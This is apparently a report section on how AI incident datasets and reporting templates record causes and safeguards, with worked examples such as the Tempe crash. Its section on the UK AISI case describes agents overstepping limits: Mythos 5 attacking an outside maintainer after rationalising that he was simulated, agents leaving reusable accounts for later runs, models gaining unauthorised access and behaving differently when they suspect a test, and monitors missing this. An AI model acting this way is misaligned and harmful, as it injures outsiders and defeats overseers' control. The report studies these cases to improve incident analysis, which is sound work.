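Most incidents will never get this kind of attention. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme, one of the classification schemes on the AI Incident Database, is an attempt to code their technical causes anyway, by combining news reports with expert judgment. Pittaras and McGregor introduced it in 2023 in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, with three kinds of label: what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed.

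A coder starts with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the articles, and then looks up which technologies were involved in earlier incidents with the same goal. From these and their own expertise, the coder infers the likely technology in the new case, and then the likely causes of failure. The coder marks each label "known" if they are nearly certain and "potential" if they are less sure but still consider it likely. They also link each label to a passage in the articles and explain their reasoning.

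In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". The system's goal was translation. Articles mentioned that Facebook had switched to neural networks and that Arabic has many dialects. The coders used these details and similar incidents to infer two causes, "distributional bias" and "limited training data". These causes are useful to someone who builds translation software, but they don't cover whether anyone who could read Arabic checked the post before the arrest, which is the safeguard a police force would want to know about.

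The first round covered 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time, with an average of 3.78 causes each. Of the labels, 48.7% were "known" and 51.3% were "potential". The averages imply about 304 labels, of which 148 were "known" and 49 were for goals. If all the goal labels were "known", only 99 of the other 255 were, or 39%. Most of the labels for technologies and causes were probably informed guesses.

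Such guesses can help an engineer decide what to investigate, but counting them is risky. If coders attribute the first few translation failures to limited training data, those labels will influence how they code the next one. The cause can then look increasingly common even though nobody has confirmed it in any of them. Keeping the "known" labels separate reduces this problem. The AI Incident Database lists the scheme's main fields as "Known AI Goal", "Known AI Technology" and "Known AI Technical Failure".

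The labels still cover only part of the database. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 labelled incidents in 2024, at most a quarter of the total, and Sidhu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no scheme had been applied to every incident. Richards and colleagues reported in 2025 that no incidents had speculative labels from experts, which is hard to reconcile with Paeth and colleagues' count. Richards and colleagues worked from tables of incidents and reports, so they may not have looked at the separate classifications.

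Coding time doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Pittaras and McGregor estimated that coding an incident takes three to five minutes once the necessary labels exist. At that speed, one person would need about 70 to 115 hours to code the 1,366 incidents that were in the database in March 2026, but the causes recorded would still be mostly "potential" ones.

The scheme also covers only technical causes. For the Tempe crash, it could record the software's failure to classify Herzberg correctly, but not Uber's decision to remove the second operator. Pittaras and McGregor recognised this limit and planned to add other perspectives later.

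### How causes combine

Safety engineers often use a fault tree to show whether each cause was enough to produce the harm or whether several had to occur together, which a list of causes doesn't show. They put the harm at the top and work downwards, asking what had to happen for it to occur. An "and" branch means that every condition below it was necessary, while an "or" branch means that any one condition below it was enough.

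In a simplified tree for Tempe, the car hits the pedestrian only if all three of these happen:

1. Uber's system doesn't brake in time.
2. Volvo's system doesn't brake in time.
3. The operator doesn't intervene in time.

Each line then has an "or" branch below it. Volvo's system might be switched off, or it might be on but miss the pedestrian. The operator might be looking away, or might be watching the road but react too slowly.

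If engineers know how often each condition occurs, they can estimate the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Uber's system fails to brake for one in 1,000 people crossing the road, Volvo's for one in five and the operator for one in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance of a crash is:

1/1,000 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/50,000

Switching off Volvo's system would make the second condition certain and the crash five times as likely, raising its chance to one in 10,000, even though Uber's software is no worse than before.

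But the failures probably wouldn't be independent. An operator who has seen the software work well for months may watch the road less closely, and darkness could make it harder for both the operator and the cameras to see. Multiplying the numbers would then make the car look safer than it is. The same company also decided how the software braked, whether Volvo's system stayed on and how many people sat in the car, so one weak safety process could weaken all three safeguards at once.

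Analysts can draw a fault tree from public reports alone, but they may not be able to tell which branches apply. For instance, the public report on the Tesla that went through a stop sign in New Jersey fits several branches. An investigator could use the tree as a list of questions, but it would look as authoritative as the tree for Tempe unless the analyst marked each branch as known or potential, as Pittaras and McGregor mark their labels.

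### Sorting the causes of the agent incident

Ezell and colleagues call their three groups of causes for agent failures system factors (how people built the agent, including its training), contextual factors (its task, tools and information) and cognitive factors (errors in its reasoning). The distinction is practical, because an investigator needs different records for each type. The attack by Mythos 5 is a good test, since the investigators could read the model's full reasoning as well as its actions. Its causes could be sorted like this:

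| Type | Possible cause | Record needed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The testers had switched off filters against cyber misuse | Test settings | The setting is certain, its effect is not |
| System | Training favoured completing tasks | Training records | Indirect |
| Contextual | The agent had open internet access | Test settings | Strong |
| Contextual | In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look unsolvable within the rules | Instructions and activity logs | Partial, as agents also broke the rules in runs without this fault |
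| Contextual | Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone | Instructions and replays | Fairly strong |
| Cognitive | The agent decided on poor grounds that real people were simulated | Logs of its reasoning | Strong that it happened, weak that it caused the attack |

The last row shows why logs may not be enough. The maintainer's project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence either way. An investigator who read this reasoning might code the incident as a misunderstanding and recommend giving agents clearer information about who is real, but the replay suggests that clearer information alone would have done little.

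Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching conclusions that let it continue with the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated rather than real. The researchers acknowledge that the logs come from the model under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify them.

Some causes don't fit neatly into any of the three groups. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and its security team found the problem through unusual network traffic. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". An agent's activity log wouldn't contain that decision, just as the sensor data from Uber's car couldn't show why there was only one operator. Sidhu and colleagues therefore want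 organisations to preserve records of design changes, documented safeguards and approval procedures as well as technical logs.

Investigators can sometimes choose a repair before they settle the cause. Without internet access, the agent could not have reached the maintainer, whatever its reasoning or training. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) therefore argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Fault trees follow the same logic, since blocking one necessary condition is enough to prevent the harm at the top. But removing internet access wouldn't help a company whose agent needs it to do its job, and that company would have more reason to care whether an explicit ban works.

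### One investigation or many records?

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's records listed 37 crashes and other incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, mostly from behind. In two, passing pedestrians vandalised the car. In one, the test car hit a bent post, and in another, a parked car. Counting these incidents would have made rear-end collisions look like the main concern. None involved a test car hitting a pedestrian, and nothing in them suggested that the software discarded an object's past positions.

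The investigation of one crash revealed these weaknesses, but it can't show how often each would lead to harm. Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, but nobody knows how many times a person crossed in front of a car while the operator was looking down. Without that number, we can't calculate how often the combination ended in a crash.

The 18 operators caught using phones also don't provide a rate of distraction. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, but it rarely checked the videos, and usually did so after a complaint. It could have measured the problem by watching a random sample of recordings, and so had evidence of a failing safeguard before anyone was hurt.

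The UK AISI case is better in this respect because the testers knew how many runs there had been. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). But the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore reflect fewer than nine separate decisions to break the rules.

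To look beyond one alarming case, Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated scenarios, running each several times with most models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1. These rates can be calculated because the number of runs is known. They apply to difficult security tasks in which earlier attempts had failed, not to ordinary use.

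The differences between models don't necessarily measure how safe they are either. Newer Anthropic models were more likely to suspect that they were being tested, which may be why they attacked less. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real network.

A developer can also search its own logs for cases like the one it has investigated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that the search had missed. It later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four and no others of similar severity.

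All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected it. This common factor points to a specific repair in how the partner sets up its tests, but a public record labelled "AI agent; Anthropic; unauthorised access" would not show it.

Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, though. The first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for closer review. In most of the rest, Claude probably had no opportunity to reach an outside system. The search may also have missed cases where the model's reasoning made a harmful action look legitimate. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's usual monitor would probably have overlooked Mythos 5's behaviour in one of its earlier incidents for that reason.

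## How should an incident dataset be judged?

Anyone can find out that Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking before the Tempe crash, because the NTSB investigated and published its findings. For most incidents, outsiders are unlikely to learn a fact like that unless a reporting form has a place for it. Four detailed templates for AI incident reports appeared in 2025 and 2026, and none has a field for what happened to each safeguard.

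### What the templates include

The OECD's template has 29 criteria. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 candidates from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that they considered essential.

Only seven fields are mandatory: the title, a description, supporting material, details about the person submitting the report, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system was related to the incident. The system's name and version are optional, as is the field for the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" it. If someone enters both a bank and its software supplier in that field, readers can't tell which company developed the system and which deployed it.

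The field for how the system relates to the incident has six main options, and people can choose several. For the bank theft, one could defend choosing at least four. The "human error" option includes an operator who configured the system incorrectly or didn't monitor it enough, which comes close to a failed safeguard. But it also includes a data scientist who trained a model on flawed data and a driver who misunderstood what a car was doing.

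*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) presents CSET's template for mandatory reporting, which includes near misses and has separate entries for the provider, operator and deployer. It also has an entry for safeguards that were "already in place before the incident occurred". This is an improvement, but a list of safeguards doesn't show what happened to each one. A report on the Tempe crash could list Volvo's emergency braking as a safeguard without mentioning that it was off. Dixon and Frase define another entry, "exposed population size", as an estimate of the people the incident harmed, so it doesn't provide the measure of exposure that most datasets lack.

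The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form that identifies the product more precisely than the other three. It has fields for the model, serial number, batch number, software version and firmware version, though batch numbers don't apply to chatbots. It names the deployer only if the deployer files the report, and has no field for the supplier of an underlying model. The company explains the cause in its own words, first in a preliminary view and later in a conclusion about root causes. The form also has a field for the number of users affected, which would leave out bystanders such as Elaine Herzberg, who wasn't using the car that hit her.

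Sidhu and colleagues published their own template in 2026. Reporters fill in a separate section for every system that may have contributed, and each section requires the model's name and version. They mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Two optional text fields cover the configuration and any safety measures. But the section on each system has no field for the company that built or ran it. If the bank's customer filled in the form, the software supplier might not appear in it.

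| | Perset and colleagues (OECD) | Dixon and Frase (CSET) | European Commission (draft) | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | One optional field for developers and deployers | Provider, operator and deployer | Provider, and the deployer if it files the report | Reporter's role and affiliation |
| Version | Optional | Through attached technical documents | Software and firmware | Required |
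| Cause | Six options, required | Technical and other factors, separately | Free text | Free text and nine options, required |
| Safeguards | No field | Those in place beforehand | No field | Optional free text |

Some of these differences reflect different purposes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a report could give enough information to explain an incident, or just enough to decide whether to investigate. It could also help show whether systems without a certain safeguard appear unusually often. An optional text field works poorly for that last purpose, because many reporters will leave it blank and someone has to read and code every answer.

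### Which reporting duties are in force?

The European Commission's form is unlikely to produce many reports soon. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) said the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems would start in August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for these systems. The postponed rules will apply to stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

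It is less clear whether the reporting duty has been postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a postponement of the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. The reporting duty is in a different chapter, so it may formally have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see who would have to report before December 2027.

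Once the duty takes effect, a provider will have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, or ten if someone died. The limit will be two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a serious incident that also breaks EU law across several countries. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) allows an incomplete first report if the provider needs more time. For AI medical devices, providers will report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a missed stroke wouldn't normally qualify. A bank's customer-support chatbot probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the duty wouldn't apply to it.

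Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The form for these reports dates from 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Lawyers and trainers are still working out what the duty covers. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI filed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents,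 according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

California's law, also in force, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, most of the definition requires actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack by Mythos 5 probably wouldn't qualify, because the model deceived an outside programmer rather than its developer, and nobody was hurt. New York has adopted the same definition, but its law doesn't take effect until 2027.

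None of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues add that EU reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different authorities, which don't have to combine them. As of December 2026, researchers who want to read mandatory AI incident reports therefore still depend mainly on single-sector registries, such as those for crashes and medical devices.

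### Eight criteria

The eight criteria below are original to this report, not an established standard. They draw on the four templates and the weaknesses of existing datasets. To apply most of them, someone would compare a random sample of perhaps 200 records with their sources.

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. Separate roles, including the supplier of an underlying model | Where the sources identify several parties, the share of records that put each one in the right role |
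| 2. Product, version and configuration | The share of records that give all three |
| 3. Status of each relevant safeguard | Where the sources describe a safeguard, the share of records that give its status correctly |
| 4. Evidence and confidence for each label | The share of labels with a supporting passage and a mark such as "known" or "estimated" |
| 5. Agreement between independent coders | Kappa for each field, from coders who haven't seen each other's labels |
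| 6. Reported missingness | The share of fields with a published figure for missing entries, divided by reason |
| 7. Exposure and contained events | The share of records that can be matched to an amount of use, and the number in which a safeguard prevented harm |
| 8. Revision after investigations | The share of investigated incidents whose records include the findings within six months |

The third criterion needs the most explanation. A safeguard could have one of six statuses:

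- **Absent:** it didn't exist. Uber had no second operator in the car at Tempe.
- **Off:** it existed, but someone had disabled it, like Volvo's emergency braking.
- **Not triggered:** it was on but never acted. The bank's identity check skips anyone who reports losing access to their email.
- **Overridden:** someone with the authority to do so set it aside, such as an employee who dismisses a fraud alert.
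- **Bypassed:** it acted, but someone got past it, such as a thief who had also broken into the customer's old email account.
- **Worked:** it stopped the harm, like the human reviewer who refused the code from Mythos 5.

One incident can need several entries, as Tempe does. Coders would also need a checklist for each type of system, because every incident lacks many safeguards that someone could have added. For support chatbots, the checklist might be an identity check, human approval for account changes and a limit on what the chatbot can do. Without a checklist, one coder might record human approval as "absent" and another might not think of it.

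Coders will disagree about borderline cases, such as a thief who knows that the bank's check skips people who report losing their email. Under the definitions, the label is "not triggered", because the check never acted, though "bypassed" seems just as natural. A coder who has only a news article may not know whether the check acted, which is a good reason to include a confidence mark for each label.

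When a dataset flags debatable coding decisions, readers can see how much its results depend on them. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, coders flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the AI agent itself had acted. Among the records where they decided that it had, 33% involved real harm, but that figure could be anywhere from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable cases are resolved.

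Measuring agreement between coders should take fairly little work. Pittaras and McGregor estimated that coding technical causes takes up to five minutes per record. At that rate, two people could independently code 200 records in about 33 hours of combined work. CSET's labels in the AI Incident Database might not need new coding, because two annotators independently classified every incident before a peer review, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page. Anyone with both original sets of labels could calculate kappa for each field.

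### The separation test

A dataset could do well on all these tests and still have codes that don't distinguish between different failures. To check this directly, someone could collect incidents that investigators have already explained and ask coders who don't know the findings to code the records. Among pairs of incidents with different failed safeguards, the score would be the share that received different codes.

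Suppose investigators have explained ten chatbot thefts. In four, the identity check skipped people who reported losing access to their email. In three, thieves got past a working check. Two chatbots had no check, and one had its check switched off. Ten incidents form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2). Both incidents had the same failure in ten of these pairs, with six pairs from the group of four, three from the group of three and one from the group of two. In the other 35 pairs, the two incidents had different failures.

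All ten records have the class label "chatbot", so the label separates none of the 35 pairs. Suppose the database adds a yes-or-no field for whether the check skipped people who reported losing their email. The field would separate the four incidents where this happened from the other six, which accounts for 24 of the pairs, or 69%. It would not separate the remaining 11 pairs, because both incidents in each would be marked "no", even though a missing check and a check that thieves got past need different repairs.

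The score alone would be easy to game. If the ten thefts involved ten different products, the product name would separate all 35 pairs, but it would also separate incidents with the same failure, and nobody could use it to find them. The test therefore needs a second score, the share of pairs with the same failure that have the same code:

| Field | Different failures separated | Same failures kept together |
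|---|---|---|
| Class label | 0 of 35 | 10 of 10 |
| Skipped for lost email, yes or no | 24 of 35 | 10 of 10 |
| Safeguard status | 35 of 35 | 10 of 10 |
| Product name, with ten products | 35 of 35 | 0 of 10 |

These scores apply only if coders can fill in every field. If they can fill in the yes-or-no field for only two of the four incidents and three of the other six, the field separates six pairs (2 × 3) instead of 24 (4 × 6). Losing half the entries removes three-quarters of the separated pairs, because comparing two incidents requires an entry for both. In the Agent Incident Registry, 97 of 487 records include the outcome of a safeguard, so only about 4% of all pairs have an outcome for both incidents.

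Running the test twice would show whether the codes or the sources are the bigger problem. Coders would use only the news articles in the first round, then add the investigators' reports in the second while keeping the same fields. If the yes-or-no field separated six pairs in the first round and 24 in the second, thin sources would account for the loss of 18 pairs. The coarse field would account for the 11 still not separated, which better journalism couldn't recover without a finer field.

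Five real incidents are enough for a small trial. In the UK AISI case, isolation of the test environment was absent because the testers had chosen open internet access. In the four cases from Anthropic's logs, it was off because a faulty configuration had connected the model. Pairing the UK AISI case with each of the other four gives four pairs of incidents with different failures. The labels "AI agent" and "Anthropic" don't distinguish the incidents in any of these pairs. The deployer field probably does in all four, but only because different organisations ran the tests, and it would do so even if both had made the same mistake.

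With so few cases, a single error can change the result a lot. In the chatbot example, the one incident with its check switched off is in nine of the 35 pairs. Investigators also tend to choose severe incidents with good evidence, so a dataset will probably do worse on its ordinary records. Neither the test nor the incident records can show whether a safeguard reduces harm.

### How the existing datasets compare

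In the next two tables, "not established" means that there isn't enough evidence to judge, not that the dataset fails. The general databases compare as follows:

| Criterion | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate roles | Developer and deployer, but no separate model supplier | Probably developer and deployer | No fields for companies |
| Product, version and configuration | Product, if known | Not established | Only in the text, if at all |
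| Safeguard status | No field | Not established | No field |
| Evidence and confidence | Articles for each record; passages and confidence marks in one added scheme | Not established | Articles for each record; confidence marks not established |
| Agreement by field | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Reported missingness | Outside estimates for some fields | Not established | Not established |
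| Exposure and contained events | Some near misses, no exposure | Some potential harms; exposure not established | Hazards, no exposure |
| Revision | Editors can revise; speed not established | Not established | Labels written once, as of 2025 |

The registries for single sectors have more detail about products, but not about safeguards:

| Criterion | Road vehicles | Medical devices | Court filings |
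|---|---|---|---|
| Separate roles | Reporting company and, on the earlier form, operator and type of driver | Manufacturer, but usually not the hospital | Type of user, but no developer |
| Product, version and configuration | Product and version, unless withheld | Brand and model; configuration not established | Tool, if known |
| Safeguard status | No field | No field | No field |
| Evidence and confidence | Company's account; confidence marks not established | Reporter's account; confidence marks not established | Court decision; confidence marks not established |
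| Agreement by field | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Reported missingness | Redactions visible, with outside estimates | Not established | Not established |
| Exposure and contained events | No mileage or near misses | Some malfunctions without injury; exposure not established | Only errors that a court noticed |
| Revision | Companies must update some fields | Not established | Not established |

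None of the six databases has an established kappa for each field. Allmendinger and colleagues measured agreement on labels they created themselves, so their figures don't apply to the original databases. This gap would be one of the easiest to close.

The Agent Incident Registry does better than all six on safeguards and missingness, but it too lacks exposure data and a measure of agreement between independent coders. *The Agent Incident Registry* rates 457 of the 487 records as high-confidence, but each rating applies to the whole record. A record can have excellent evidence that an agent deleted a database and none about the safeguard that should have stopped it. The researchers also planned a corrections process independent of their employer, but it wasn't yet running when they froze the data.

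The eight results should be kept separate rather than added into one score, because doing well on one criterion can make another harder to meet. Two coders will nearly always agree that AskBank is a chatbot, but they will agree less often on whether a thief bypassed its identity check. A database that added a field for bypassed safeguards could become more useful even as its average kappa fell.

### What finer reporting costs

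A company that knows the answer can quickly choose one of six statuses, but finding the answer can take months. The NTSB published its report on the Tempe crash the year after it happened. More automatic logging would help, but it can't replace people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

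The number of reports matters as well as their length. The European Commission defends its focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that need no action. Dixon and Frase want to include near misses, because they can reveal what prevented the harm, but would leave out hazards that haven't led to an event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that the research literature generally supports incident reporting, but that doesn't settle how much companies should report. A reasonable compromise is to require a short first report for every qualifying incident, and a full report for the most severe incidents and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because detailed reports on severe incidents alone would mostly show safeguards that failed.

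Companies may also object that versions and configurations are trade secrets, as Tesla did about its narratives. But competitors would learn almost nothing from a report that a safeguard was off, and engineers elsewhere could learn that a safeguard someone can disable needs a warning light. The risk of copycat attacks is more serious. If a bank reported that its identity check skips people who claim to have lost their email, thieves could try the same story at other banks. Regulators could publish such details after a fix, or after a fixed period so that a company can't keep them secret by delaying the fix. *The Agent Incident Registry* limits the risk by including only short excerpts and no new attack code.

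Legal exposure is harder to deal with. The European Commission's form includes a statement that filing it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a similar assurance for general-purpose models, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But these statements may not stop an injured person from using the facts in the report, and a safeguard that a company switched off to save money could look like negligence. A company that codes its own incident therefore has a reason to prefer "bypassed", which directs attention to the attacker, over "absent".

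That is a strong reason to have someone else assign the status. Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency modelled on the NTSB, which could establish which safeguards were in place and failed. It could investigate only a small share of incidents, but if it occasionally checked the companies' own codes against the evidence, companies would take a greater risk by falsely coding a safeguard as "bypassed".

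Investigators also need intact evidence. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. Such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. This requirement could slightly delay an urgent repair, but a company can first save a copy of the old version and its logs.

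Detailed records can also expose the people harmed. A record with a hospital, a date, a rare injury and a product version might identify a patient even without a name. Chat logs are riskier because they can reveal health problems or thoughts of suicide. Replacing names with codes isn't always enough, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which people recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. But most of the eight criteria require details about the system, not the victim. Investigators could keep the logs, while the public record gave the exact software version and safeguard status, described the harmed party only as "bank customer", and gave only the month of the incident.

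### Which criteria matter for which use?

An engineer designing a support chatbot needs the safeguard's status, the configuration and the evidence, but does not need exposure data. Kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, matters less to someone who will read the sources anyway.

For research on how companies respond to harm, it matters most that a dataset records roles separately and that there is agreement on who the deployer was. The dataset often doesn't need to record versions or safeguards. Richards and colleagues learned a good deal about companies' responses from records that included neither.

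A regulator that wants early warnings can accept coarse labels and thin evidence, as long as reports arrive quickly and it has the power to demand more information. It needs the product's name to know whom to ask. Reports of events that a safeguard contained are especially valuable, because an identity check that stops a thousand thieves in a week is a warning for every bank that lacks one. Updating the reports becomes important later if the regulator bases a rule on its early understanding of the events.

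Ranking companies or measuring whether a safeguard reduces harm demands the most from a dataset. It requires exposure, agreement, versions and a full account of what is missing. Legal duties to report can also distort the results. *The Agent Incident Registry* mentions a public collection of data breaches whose maintainers warn that reporting laws skew which breaches it contains. If California published its reports, frontier developers could seem more dangerous than smaller companies that don't have to report. An insurer that set prices by those counts would charge the most to the companies with the strictest reporting duties, whether or not their products caused more harm.
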